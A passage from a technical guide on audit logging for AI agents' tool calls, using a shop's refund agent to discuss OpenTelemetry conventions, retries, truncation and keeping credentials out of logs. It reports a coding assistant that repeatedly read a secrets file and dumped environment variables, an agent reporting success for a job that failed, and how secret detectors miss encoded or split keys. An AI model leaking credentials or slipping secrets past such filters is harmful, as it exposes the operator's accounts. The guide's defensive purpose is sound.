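A trace with all the opt-in fields can therefore contain both versions of the arguments and both versions of the result, but in different spans, so a reader has to join them by call ID. A small formatting difference can make this fail. In OpenTelemetry's own example of a conversation, the ID on the result begins with a space and the ID on the call doesn't, so software that looked for an exact match wouldn't find it.

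The parent step also needs to be recorded carefully. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span that can contain the agent's ID and version and a conversation ID. In a typical trace, the model calls and tool executions are siblings under this span. The nesting shows which run a refund belonged to, but the reader needs the call ID to find the model response that proposed it. The shop's record avoids this lookup by identifying the response directly.

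OpenTelemetry defines the result field only for successful executions. If the payment service refuses a refund and explains why, `error.type` can hold a short code such as "500" or "timeout", but the tool span has no dedicated field for the explanation. The shop would have to add its own fields for the explanation, the retry number and the tool's version.

### Why content capture is opt-in

Arguments and results may contain sensitive data, and OpenTelemetry warns about this beside both fields. In its general guidance, OpenTelemetry adds that instructions, inputs and outputs are often large, that regulations may restrict their storage, and that the people who maintain a system shouldn't always be able to read its users' data. Software that follows its conventions should therefore leave this content out unless a developer asks for it.

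That default is sensible for a debugging trace, which many employees may be able to open, but poor for an audit log, because the shop's investigator couldn't find out the amount of a refund.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. A developer can also record it directly in the spans, which suits test systems or places where trace storage meets the privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends saving the content in a separate store and putting a reference to it in the span. That store can have its own access rights, much like the split record described earlier.

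A developer can attach a function that uploads the content. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, that function should run even if random sampling will discard the trace, so the content may be kept without its trace. But the function receives the instructions and the messages to and from the model, so the shop still has to save the executed arguments and the tool's original output itself. The conventions also have no common format yet for references to the uploaded content. The document has only a "TODO" there, and another in place of the rules for streamed output.

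### Two spans for one call

If the refund tool runs on a separate MCP server, the harness and the server may each produce their own trace. Without a common identifier, nobody can reliably match the requests in one trace to those in the other. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database company, explains how OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions link the two. The client creates a span named after the method and the tool, such as `tools/call query-orders`, and sends the trace's identifier with the request. The server can then place its own span beneath the client's. The Go library documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) carries this information in the request's `params._meta` field.

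The spans can also contain the protocol version, the session ID and the protocol's request ID. The request ID is different from the model's call ID, so the harness should save both. If the payment service issues its own refund number, one refund has at least three identifiers, and an investigator needs all of them to trace it from the conversation to the bank.

One call can easily look like two in such a trace. Under the conventions, if other software already records the tool's execution, the protocol's instrumentation should add its fields to the existing span instead of creating another. But the client and the server still each record a span for the same call, so anyone who counts refunds by counting `tools/call` spans has to count only the client's or only the server's.

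### Conventions that are still changing

OpenTelemetry classes all these conventions as "Development", so their names and structure may change. According to Greptime, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, and version 1.41 began requiring the name of an `execute_tool` span to include the tool's name.

The conventions have also moved to a separate repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that version 1.42 of the main conventions transferred the definitions there in June and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's old attribute list, *Gen AI*, now marks each field as moved. Wang points out that the "deprecated" labels in the main repository are there only because of the move, and do not mean that OpenTelemetry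 has abandoned the conventions.

Old and new attribute names can appear in the same log. OpenTelemetry says libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old names until the operator sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss every entry that uses the older `gen_ai.system`.

Greptime considers building on the conventions now a reasonable bet. Wang also favours adopting them, but advises companies to stick to one version and test it. Greptime and Wang's employer both sell related software, though the advice seems sound for debugging traces. An audit log may have to stay readable for years, so the shop would do better to keep its own record in a format it controls and export a copy that uses OpenTelemetry's names. The `format` field shows which set of definitions applies to the record.

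### What products record by default

Defaults vary a great deal. Three examples cover an agent, a tracing library and a gateway:

| Product | Arguments and results by default | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent for cloud systems | Recorded | Look in the right table; check for missing fields |
| OpenTelemetry's library for OpenAI's Python software | Left out | Switch on message content; add spans for the shop's own tools |
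| TrueFoundry's gateway | Depends on an export option that removes them | Check the option; record tools that bypass the gateway |

Microsoft turns on audit logging automatically for every such agent. Its listed fields for a tool call don't include a retry number, a tool version or separate fields for the proposed and executed arguments. The agent's log page opens with a query on the `traces` table, but the tool calls are in `customEvents`. An investigator who didn't change the query could wrongly conclude that the agent had done nothing.

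The Python library needs one line of code to start tracing model calls. It records message text only if the developer turns that option on, and Greptime notes that many such libraries use a setting named `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. Even then, the messages contain the refund as the model proposed it. The refund function runs in the shop's own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic tracing doesn't cover.

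TrueFoundry, which published Wang's article, sells a gateway that can export traces to other systems. Its "Exclude Request Data" option removes inputs and outputs from the export but keeps timings, token counts and model names. This is useful for privacy, but an operator who turns it on for that reason might not realise that the exported trace can no longer be used to settle a dispute about an amount.

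Documentation may be out of date, so it's worth making one refund in a test account and comparing the entry it produces with the shop's list of fields. The comparison takes a few minutes.

### Arguments that change before the tool runs

The harness supplied the currency in the example. A supervisor's correction needs a more detailed entry in the list of changes, with the old and new amounts, the supervisor's identifier and the time.

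The arguments can also change after approval. Suppose the supervisor approves 40 dollars, and a hook then changes the amount to 40 euros because the order came from Germany. The record contains both the proposed and executed calls, but the supervisor didn't see the change to euros and may not have seen the rule that caused it. The harness should save the arguments as the supervisor approved them and copy the executed arguments immediately before it sends the request.

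When the agent writes a program and passes it to a tool, the whole program is the argument. The log may hold the only copy, so a hash alone would be of little use. Even the full text may not show what happened. For example, the command `rm *.tmp` deletes every file in the current folder whose name ends in `.tmp`, but the shell finds those files only when the command runs. To make such a call easier to understand, the harness can also record the working folder and the version of the language that ran the code. To establish which files the command deleted, it needs a list of the folder's contents or a trace from the operating system.

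### Blocked calls and parallel calls

If a rule blocks a refund call, the record still needs the proposed arguments. The executed arguments and the start and end times are `null`, the status is "blocked", and another field names the rule and its version. Logging that relies only on `execute_tool` spans can miss these calls because no tool executed.

A reviewer can also answer in place of the tool, as LangChain's software allows. The harness should then record the reviewer as the source of the result, so that nobody mistakes the answer for a reply from the payment service.

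Replies to parallel calls can arrive out of order, so matching them to calls by ID is safer than matching them by order. Suppose the model proposes refunds of 40 and 15 dollars in a single response. The harness sends both at the same time, and the reply for the 15-dollar refund arrives first. Software that matched replies by order would attach the 15-dollar confirmation to the 40-dollar refund.

The times and the parent step also help an investigator judge what information the model had when it proposed each call. Both refunds come from the same response, so the model can't have had the result of one when it proposed the other. If the log listed only the end times, the calls would look like two successive decisions.

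### Accepted, partial and unknown results

Many logs allow only "success" and "failure". Neither fits a request that a service has accepted but not carried out, or one that timed out. The shop could use these statuses instead:

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Blocked | A rule or a person stopped the call before it ran |
| Failed | The service replied that it didn't carry out the request |
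| Accepted | The service took the request but hasn't reported that the work is finished |
| Completed | The service reported that the work is finished |
| Partial | Only part of the work or part of the output is available |
| Unknown | The harness got no usable reply |

The harness should record a timed-out refund as "unknown", because the payment service may have issued it. The error field can contain "timeout" and the number of seconds the harness waited. If the reply arrives later, the harness should add a new entry with the same call ID and leave the first entry unchanged, because the first entry shows that the model had no answer at 09:14:40.

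The harness also has to check the contents of the reply. In MCP, a tool can report its own failure in a technically successful response by setting the `isError` field to true. Software that checks only whether a response arrived will record the failed call as a success. A tracing library can make a similar mistake if it closes the span before reading the error.

Streamed output arrives in pieces. If the agent requests a list of 3,000 orders and the connection breaks after 1,800, the record should contain the pieces that arrived, their total size, and a flag showing that the stream did not finish. Without the flag, the 1,800 orders would look like the complete list. The harness usually doesn't need to log each piece separately, but it should save the time the last one arrived, especially if the agent began to act before the stream had finished.

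Background jobs can outlast the agent's run. If a tool replies "job 77 started", the status is "accepted", even though the call itself ended normally. The harness saves the job number, and a separate program can ask the service about the job later and add an entry when it finishes:

| Time | Call ID | Job | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00:02 | call_9Tz4 | 77 | accepted |
| 18:00:05 | | | agent ends its run with the message "The archive is ready" |
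| 18:25:40 | call_9Tz4 | 77 | failed: disk full |

If the log had stopped when the agent's run ended, it would contain an accepted request and the agent's confident closing message. The entry 25 minutes later shows that the archive was never ready.

MCP has notices for progress on long operations and for cancelling a request, both of which appear in the list of methods in OpenTelemetry's *MCP*. The harness should log a cancellation as an attempt to stop the work. A job may already have finished by the time the notice arrives, so "cancelled" is the wrong final status unless the service confirms it. (Even a service's report of completion doesn't prove that the change took place, which is the subject of a later section.)

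### What the tool returned and what the model received

Harnesses often shorten a long result before passing it to the model. Suppose the shop's agent reads a customer's payment history before making the refund. The history has 300 lines, and line 250 shows that an employee has already refunded the 40 dollars by hand. The harness passes on only the first 200 lines, so the agent doesn't see the earlier refund and makes another.

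An investigator needs both the full history and the shortened version to discover that the harness removed line 250. With only the full history, they would think the agent had ignored the line, and with only the shortened version, they might suspect the employee had never entered the refund.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a framework that evaluates agents from their recorded runs, checks whether a tool's output was correct separately from whether the model reported it faithfully. If a tool returns a fare of 5,000 dollars and the model tells the user 1,000, the framework counts this as a hallucination, not a tool fault. It can judge the tool's output because its test environments contain the right answers, which a live shop doesn't have. In a live system, an investigator also has to rule out the possibility that the harness altered the output before it reached the model.

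The record should therefore include the size of the full result, the size of the version shown, and the rule that produced it, such as "first 200 lines". A reader could then recreate the shorter text by applying the rule to the full result, unless the code had a bug or someone has changed the rule since. Because of that risk, it's better to save the shown text as well when the call leads to a refund or another serious action.

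Some harnesses use a second model to summarise long results. No simple rule can recreate these summaries, so the log needs to include the summary's text, the name of the model that wrote it and a link to the original output.

### Storing large outputs once

Saving full results doesn't have to mean saving the same text again and again. The harness can put each output in a separate store under its own hash, and the log entry then contains only the hash as a pointer. It works like this:

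1. The harness takes the complete output, before shortening it, and removes any passwords or keys (covered in the next section).
2. It computes a hash of what is left.
3. If the store has nothing under that hash, the harness saves the output there.
4. The harness writes the log entry, with the hash, the size and the type of content.

The harness has to store a tool's output before it writes the log entry that points to that output. If it wrote the entry first and then crashed, the entry would point to output that was never stored.

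For example, the shop's agent reads the product catalogue, a file of about 2 MB, three times in one morning (the hashes here are shortened):

| Time | Pointer | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | `sha256:7f3a…c1` | 2,000,000 |
| 09:10 | `sha256:7f3a…c1` | 2,000,000 |
| 11:40 | `sha256:b21c…9e` | 2,000,340 |

The store contains two catalogues instead of three. The pointers show that someone changed the catalogue between 09:10 and 11:40, which could explain why the agent quoted two different prices. At 500 reads a day, full copies would take up 1 GB, while two stored versions and 500 pointers of 100 bytes each take up just over 4 MB.

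Using hashes to avoid storing duplicate outputs saves no space if each output differs slightly. A catalogue that begins with the current time has a new hash on every read, so the harness would save a new copy each time. The harness could remove the time before hashing, but then the stored output would not be exactly what the tool returned, and the harness would have to record the removal.

Deletion becomes harder because several log entries may point to the same output. If one entry must be kept for six months and another for 14 days, the output must be kept for six months. A customer's request to erase their data may also affect entries from several runs. The storage system needs a list of the entries that use each output. The shop also shouldn't combine outputs from customers whose data it has to keep apart.

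The tool definitions that the harness sends to the model suit this kind of storage well because they can be large but rarely change from one call to the next. OpenTelemetry advises against including them in full by default because of their size. A pointer would let an investigator recover the exact definition the model received.

### Truncated arguments

Logging software may cut off values above a certain length, and this can change their meaning. The following SQL statement closes one order:

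`UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 1042`

The first 35 characters also form a complete statement:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed'`

The truncated statement would close every order in the table. An investigator who found it in the log would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A 1,000-character limit could cut the condition from a longer statement in the same way.

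OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten individual messages as long as it preserves their JSON structure. This keeps the log searchable, but it also makes a shortened entry look intact. The harness should mark every value it shortens and save the original length and a hash of the full value. For calls that change something, it's safer to keep long arguments complete in the content store.

Storage systems have their own size limits and may shorten an entry that the harness sent in full. The operator can check for this by sending a long argument that ends in a known word, then searching for that word in the finished log.

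### Reused call IDs

The double refund could disappear from the log because of a badly chosen key. Suppose the first request times out and the harness tries again under the same call ID:

| Sent at | Call ID | Retry number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | call_7Qm2 | 0 | unknown (timeout) |
| 09:14:40 | call_7Qm2 | 1 | accepted |

If the harness retries a refund request under the same call ID and the database allows only one entry per ID, the second attempt overwrites the first. The investigator then finds a single accepted refund, although the harness sent two requests and the payment service may have acted on both. If the log instead adds separate start and end entries, and the first reply arrives after the second request has gone out, the call ID doesn't show which attempt that reply belongs to.

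Each record of a start, end or late reply should include the run ID, call ID and retry number, which together identify the attempt. The run ID is necessary because some software restarts its call numbering in each conversation.

When the model itself retries after the timeout, it proposes a new refund call, which gets its own call ID and a retry number of 0. Neither field links it to the earlier call, so the harness can add a `possible_retry_of` field when the tool and arguments match. The harness should not record the call as a confirmed retry, because a customer may be due two refunds of 40 dollars.

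Retries inside a network library are the hardest to record. The shop can configure the library to report each attempt, or turn off its automatic retries and have the harness retry the call instead, recording each attempt as a new entry.

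## Keeping passwords and keys out of the log

A full record of a call can include the password or key that gave the agent access. If the record includes the key to the payment service, anyone who can read the log can issue refunds. Passwords, API keys (long strings that identify a program to a service) and access tokens (which work like temporary keys) are called secrets here because each gives access to whoever holds it.

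### How secrets get in

The refund record shown earlier contains no key, because the refund tool adds it after the harness has copied the arguments. Other calls are less tidy:

| Route | Example | How the secret reaches the log |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization header | `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer TOKEN"` | The header is part of the command |
| Connection string | `postgres://shop:PASSWORD@db/orders` | The agent passes it to a database tool |
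| Environment dump | `env` | The command prints every environment variable, and developers often keep keys there |
| Configuration file | `cat .env` | The result is the whole file |
| URL | `https://files.example/report?token=TOKEN` | The address is an argument |
| Error message | `cannot connect to postgres://shop:PASSWORD@db` | The database software repeats the connection string |

Agents also repeat secrets they have already received. *Soei* (2026), which presents a logging system for programming agents, counts strings that look like credentials in five months of one developer's raw agent logs. They appeared in 16 of 45 sessions and 1,326 records. Of those records, 44 were prompts that a person had written, 654 were the agents' messages, and 628 were tool arguments. Filtering only the prompts would therefore have missed 97 percent of them.

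Some secrets get into the log through debugging code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent, and found problems in 520. Among the 1,371 issues that came from careless programming, 73.5 percent were print statements that displayed a credential. In a normal program, the text would appear on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness captures it as a tool result and passes it to the model.

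Developers also write keys into files that the agent reads at the start of every session, such as CLAUDE.md. In more than eight out of ten cases in Radware's *The New .env*, a person had typed the key there, not the AI. (Passwords typed into web pages and visible in screenshots come later.)

### Leaks through tool output and saved commands

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an incident in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to get one access token from a configuration file that also held production passwords and a token for a personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, the assistant printed all the computer's environment variables instead.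 It then said it had leaked secrets into the tool output and advised replacing them. The account comes from the security company NordLayer, whose monitoring product found the incident.

Saved approvals have leaked secrets on a larger scale. When a developer allows Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run a command without asking again, it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. About 2 percent of the repositories with such a file exposed secrets, 2,539 in total. Anthropic replied that Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file, so somebody must have added it by hand. Apiiro points out that this setting isn't copied with the project to another machine.

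The same file turns up in published software packages. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a search for it, and TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 30 of the 428 packages found with the file contained working credentials.

Secrets that a company deletes from its own log can remain in another company's log. Researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing traceable fake secrets. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers could use ordinary logging functions to view and keep customers' prompts. Thieves stole a couple of hundred of the fake cloud keys from compromised providers and tried some within hours. A secret in a tool result goes to the model provider before the company can delete it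 from its own log, so it is best to keep secrets away from the agent.

### Giving the agent a reference

The strongest defence is to give the agent the name of a credential instead of its value. A separate program, often called a broker, exchanges the name for the real key after the harness has recorded the call:

1. The model proposes a refund with the argument `"credential": "payments-live"`.
2. The harness saves the arguments as they stand.
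3. The broker checks that this agent may use this credential with this service, then adds the key and sends the request.
4. The broker removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest back.

The name "payments-live" also shows an investigator which account the agent used. The harness should log the credential's version number too, because the name stays the same when the shop replaces the key.

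*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, puts the broker in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the broker inserts the key before forwarding it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that also performs remote logins on the agent's behalf and keeps its own audit trail, but the paper includes only a plan for testing it and no results. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a commercial broker. Agent code completed an authenticated call without ever holding a reusable credential, and unrelated addresses received no credential. The researchers used their own account and read-only requests, so the test shows that the method can work but not how well it resists an attacker.

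A hijacked agent can't steal the key, but it can still request refunds through the broker, so the broker's permissions matter as much as its secrecy. A reference protects only the records made before step 3. If a network library on the broker's machine writes a debugging log, that log may contain the real header. The broker also can't protect secrets it doesn't manage, such as a new API key that a cloud service returns when the agent creates an account.

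### Declared fields and known secrets

When a secret does reach the harness, the next best defence is to declare which fields hold secrets. The definition of a login tool can mark `password` as secret, and the harness then removes that field from every log entry, whatever it contains. This works for a weak password like "summer2026", which no detector would recognise by its form. The harness should also treat the `Authorization`, `Cookie` and `Set-Cookie` headers as secret.

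The harness can extend this method to commands. In `PGPASSWORD=summer2026 psql`, it can identify the password by the variable name. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers and masks the values of such variables. The software reads a program's environment in memory and filters it before recording anything. This approach would also suit operating-system traces, which often include full command lines. Declared fields don't help if the agent copies the password into a free-text note.

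The third defence is to search for the exact secrets that the harness or broker issued to the session. This catches a database password even in an error message or the agent's closing text. False alarms are rare if the secret is long. If the database password were "orders", the search would blank out much of the shop's log, so it would be better to use a longer password.

Exact matching can't find secrets that nobody issued to the agent. In the TechRadar incident, a harness's list might have included the one token the assistant was supposed to use, but not the production passwords beside it.

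### Patterns and entropy

The last defence is to guess which strings are secrets. Many keys have a recognisable format, so a pattern can match them by their prefix, permitted characters and length. For example, Amazon's cloud keys often begin with "AKIA", and one kind of GitHub token begins with "ghp_".

Small mistakes in a pattern can make a scanner miss all or part of a key. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different kinds of text. Some rules in Mishra's own scanner required a key to end at a word boundary, but a hyphen followed by a quotation mark doesn't form one. About one in 64 keys for the mail service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed those. Other rules matched all but the last character. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, accepted only certain characters after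 a key and so missed most types of credential in some contexts.

Passwords and many tokens have no fixed format, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. Shannon entropy, in bits per character, is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, give two strings that show the weakness of this measure. The first is the harmless phrase `ThisIsAReallyLongString`. Of its 23 characters, 13 appear once and 5 appear twice, so

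*H* = 13 × (1/23) × log₂ 23 + 5 × (2/23) × log₂ (23/2) ≈ 4.09.

The second, `2b95710rD1e6287e69Z8f2E24373449d879b70c7601B3x9`, looks like a real key. It has 47 characters, 21 of them distinct, and an entropy of about 4.12. Basak and colleagues print 4.08 for the key and 4.11 for the phrase, so they appear to have swapped the two results. Either way, the gap is too small for a useful threshold.

*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with a default entropy threshold of 3.5. At that threshold, an entropy test alone would flag both strings but miss "summer2026", which has an entropy of 2.92. It would miss every password of 11 characters or fewer, because the entropy of a string of *n* characters is at most log₂ *n*, and log₂ 11 is 3.46. Scanners therefore do better when they combine entropy with nearby words such as "password" or "token".

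### How accurate the detectors are

A secret scanner's precision is the share of the strings it flags that really are secrets, and its recall is the share of secrets that it flags. Basak and colleagues compared nine scanners on 818 code repositories in 2023, and none did well on both measures. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, at 75 percent, but found only 36 percent of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks found 88 percent, but its precision was 46 percent.

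*IssueGuard* (2026) compared scanners on bug reports and similar messages. Its own tool, which uses a language model to judge the surrounding text, reached about 92 percent precision and 93 percent recall. The newest comparison, by Gorijala, tested nine scanners on 198 values from code that one organisation's 56 web applications send to browsers. Gorijala's own scanner came first, with 87 percent precision and 80 percent recall.

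The results for TruffleHog, another popular scanner, vary strikingly:

| Comparison | Text scanned | TruffleHog: precision, recall | Gitleaks: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Code repositories | 6%, 52% | 46%, 88% |
| *IssueGuard* | Issue reports | 55%, 94% | 49%, 90% |
| Gorijala | Code sent to browsers | 90%, 36% | not tested |

The tests differed in TruffleHog's version and settings, the text scanned and the kinds of secret. None of the three comparisons used agent logs, so the shop can't assume its own recall would match any of these figures.

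Gorijala's ranking needs particular caution because Gorijala wrote the winning scanner knowing which credential types this organisation used. Of the 198 values, 40 are identifiers that aren't secret on their own, and another 37 are encrypted settings that no other scanner recognised. When four of the other scanners were given six extra rules for the organisation's credentials, the best of them were statistically indistinguishable from Gorijala's on unencrypted text. For the shop, writing rules for its own kinds of key probably matters more than which scanner it picks.

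### A million values with 1,000 secrets

Suppose the shop's log receives a million values, of which 1,000 are secrets. A detector catches 90 percent of the secrets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless values.

| | Removed | Left in the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless values | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

The detector removes 900 secrets and 999 harmless values from the log, and leaves 100 secrets in it. Its precision is 900/1,899, or 47 percent, even though it correctly keeps 99.9 percent of the harmless values.

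The stronger defences, declared fields and exact matching, reduce the number of missed secrets. If they catch 800 of the secrets first, the detector has only 200 left to find, and at the same recall it misses 20. They hardly change the number of harmless values wrongly flagged, because almost all harmless values still go through the detector.

Some of those harmless values may be important evidence. *NovaFabric* (2026), an earlier paper on the agent-run recorder of the same name, warns that the recorder's rules can mistake the identifiers of software versions and files for secrets. The shop's log contains call IDs, refund numbers and hashes that point to stored outputs, and a detector that removed them would break the links between entries. The harness should exempt the fields it fills in itself, but not text that came from the model or a tool.

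### Redacting before storage and truncation

Each defence belongs at a different point between the proposed call and the saved entry:

| Defence | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Credential reference | The broker adds the key after the harness has recorded the call |
| Declared fields | In the harness, while the arguments are still separate fields |
| Exact match | In the broker for replies, and in the harness on the complete text of the entry |
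| Patterns and entropy | In the harness, on whatever text remains |
| Shortening and storage | Only after all the redaction |

The harness redacts only the logged copy, because a login would fail if `[REDACTED]` replaced the password. Redacting what the model receives is a separate choice. The secret scanner in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) can replace secrets before the agent continues, but it also has a detection mode that only reports them. An operator who forgot to switch out of detection mode would receive warnings while the secrets still reached the log.

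Secrets have to be redacted before a log entry is saved, because saved entries are soon copied into backups, search indexes and other teams' tools. *Soei* examined raw logs in which the secrets were already on disk. The new ledger, which filters each record before saving it, contained no matches for the same kinds of string.

Redaction also has to come before truncation. Take this connection string near the end of a long result:

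`postgres://shop:Plum-Tart-88@db.internal/orders`

A common pattern for finding passwords in URLs matches a colon, the password and then an @ sign. If the logging software first cuts the text right after the password, the pattern no longer matches and the whole password stays in the log.

If the redaction software crashes, the harness should save the entry without its content and mark it "content withheld". Saving the raw text would expose secrets, and dropping the entry would hide the call.

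The recorder described in *NovaFabric* (2026) scans its files before it writes the summary of a run, then scans the redacted output again. A second scan with the same rules can catch a step that failed to run, but not a secret the rules don't cover. The documentation lists passwords, bearer tokens and connection strings among the gaps, and these are among the secrets most likely to appear in an agent's log.

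The shop can test its redaction by planting fake secrets, but such a test is easy to get wrong. The earlier NovaFabric paper withdrew a recall figure of 100 percent because the test had never exercised the redaction, and the one planted token matched none of the scanner's fourteen patterns. In a new test, the software removed all fourteen planted credentials in each of ten runs, which shows that it works on formats it has rules for. The shop should also plant an ordinary password and put its fakes in arguments, results and error messages, then search the stored log for them.

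### Keeping evidence after redaction

If the harness simply deletes a secret, an investigator may not realise that anything was there. A typed marker gives the kind of value removed and the reason:

```json
"token": {
  "redacted": "api_key",
  "credential": "payments-live",
  "found_by": "exact match",
  "keyed_hash": "k7:9c41…e0"
}
```

The last field is a keyed hash, often written HMAC(*k*, *v*), where *v* is the secret and *k* is a separate key that the harness keeps outside the log. Equal secrets produce equal keyed hashes, so a reader can compare two secrets without seeing either. Suppose the agent reads a configuration file at 10:02 and sends a request to an unknown website at 10:05. Without the hashes, the markers would show only that the file and the request each contained an API key. If the hashes match, the agent sent the key it had just read.

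The comparison works only if the harness hashes exactly the same characters each time. It has to leave out the word "Bearer" before a token, and a faulty pattern that drops the final character, like those Mishra found, would produce a different hash. The "k7" in the example identifies the hashing key. After the shop changes that key, it can't match new entries with old ones, so it might change the key yearly instead of daily.

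*SlotGuard* (2026) filters what an agent sends to its model provider, replacing each secret with a fake of the same format. It uses fakes because a bare marker such as `API_KEY` removes cues that the model uses to plan its next call. That makes sense for a working agent, but in an audit log a realistic fake could send an investigator looking for a key that never existed, so the value would have to be labelled as a substitute.

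### Why a plain hash fails for a six-digit code

An ordinary hash does little to hide the six-digit login codes that many services send by text message, just as it does little to hide a refund amount. There are only a million possible codes, so a laptop can find the right one by trying them all in about a second.

Adding a random value, called a salt, to each code before hashing doesn't help if the log also contains the salt, because the attacker can include it in every guess. A deliberately slow hash helps a little. At a tenth of a second per guess, a million guesses take about 28 hours on one processor, or less than 20 minutes on a hundred.

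A keyed hash stops this search as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. Someone who can make the agent submit codes and also read the log could still match each code to its hash by submitting the codes one at a time, though a million login attempts should be easy to notice. Login codes usually expire within minutes, but a customer's six-digit PIN also has only a million possible values and may stay valid for years. If nobody needs to compare such values, the harness should save only the marker, without the hash.

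### Omitting, summarising or encrypting the arguments

An operator can also leave all arguments out of the log because they may be sensitive. The audit stream in Solace's software for connecting agents contains no tool arguments, prompts, model responses, authorization headers or cookies. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the entry for a tool call lists the user, agent, tool, session and duration, plus an error if the call failed. Solace presents this as a way to show who did what without recording the content. The error field is still worth checking, because an error message can repeat a connection string.

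Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, saves hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. A summary could keep details such as an amount and an order number. But the package redacts by matching common formats, so a secret in an unusual format could remain in the summary.

The third option is to keep the original arguments in the encrypted store described earlier. The harness can use public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a different key decrypts it. If the harness has only the encryption key, someone who takes over the harness can't read older entries.

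| | No arguments | Hashes and summaries | Encrypted originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader find out the refund amount? | No | If the summary includes it | Yes, with permission |
| Can a reader tell whether two calls were identical? | No | Yes | Yes, with permission |
| What happens to a secret that the detector misses? | It never enters the log | It may stay readable in the summary | It stays encrypted |
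| Can the shop restore a value removed by mistake? | No | No | Yes |

No single option suits every call. Leaving out the arguments is reasonable for a log that many employees can search, if another record has the details. For refunds, the shop needs the original arguments, but it should remove known credentials even from the encrypted copy, because an investigator who has the reference and keyed hash doesn't need a working payment key.

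Values that only a detector flagged are harder to decide about, because about half of them in the worked example are harmless. The shop could keep them encrypted for two weeks and then delete them. That would give it time to restore evidence removed by mistake, and would let it use a more aggressive detector. The cost is a store in which nearly half the values are real secrets, so two people should have to approve each decryption, and each one should leave its own log entry. (Encryption doesn't take personal data outside the legal rules on deletion.)

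### Encoded and split secrets

A secret can also appear in encoded form. Base64, a common encoding, writes data using only letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone can reverse it. Chen and colleagues show a skill whose developer had written a client secret into the code in Base64. Web logins that use the "Basic" method always encode the username and password this way.

The harness can add encoded versions of known secrets to its search list. Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so the same password looks different depending on whether it starts at the first, second or third byte of a group, and the list needs a version for each. In URLs, characters such as @ may also be replaced with codes like %40. A detector can instead decode anything that looks encoded and scan the result, with a limit on how many layers of encoding it removes.

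Filters can also miss secrets that are split up. When output is streamed, one chunk may end in the middle of a key, and neither half will match a pattern. The harness has to hold back the end of each chunk until the next one arrives, or redact only after joining them. A program might also build a key from two variables, or print one half in each of two calls. Searching the whole run for known secrets might catch some of this, but no filter will catch an agent that encrypts a secret or spells it out in words. Withholding the secret from the agent prevents it from leaking the secret in any form.

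### What to do after a leak

If the shop finds a working key in its log, it should replace the key before deleting the entry. Deleting the entry doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the key, and the thieves in the Dragos test needed only hours.

1. Create a new key, switch the shop's tools to it and disable the old one.
2. Ask the payment service for every request made with the old key since the entry first appeared, and compare them with the harness's log.
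3. Search for other copies in backups, exported traces, error reports and chat transcripts.
4. Remove the copies, and record who removed what and when.
5. Find out how the key got in, then add a rule and a planted test secret for that route.

Step 3 can take much longer than people expect. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, an average of about nine copies each. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from 107 original repositories were still present in more than 50 independent copies.

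The shop can compute the keyed hash of the leaked key and look for the same hash in other entries, which shows where the redaction worked and which agents handled the key. It also has to search for the key itself, because the places where redaction failed have no marker. An agent running that second search would put the key back into the log if its command contained the key.

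## Writing a record before an irreversible operation

The harness should save one record before any call the shop can't undo and another after it. In the earlier example, the payment service took almost two seconds to respond to the refund request. If the harness wrote nothing until the response arrived, a crash in that time could leave a refund with no entry.

### Write-ahead logging in databases

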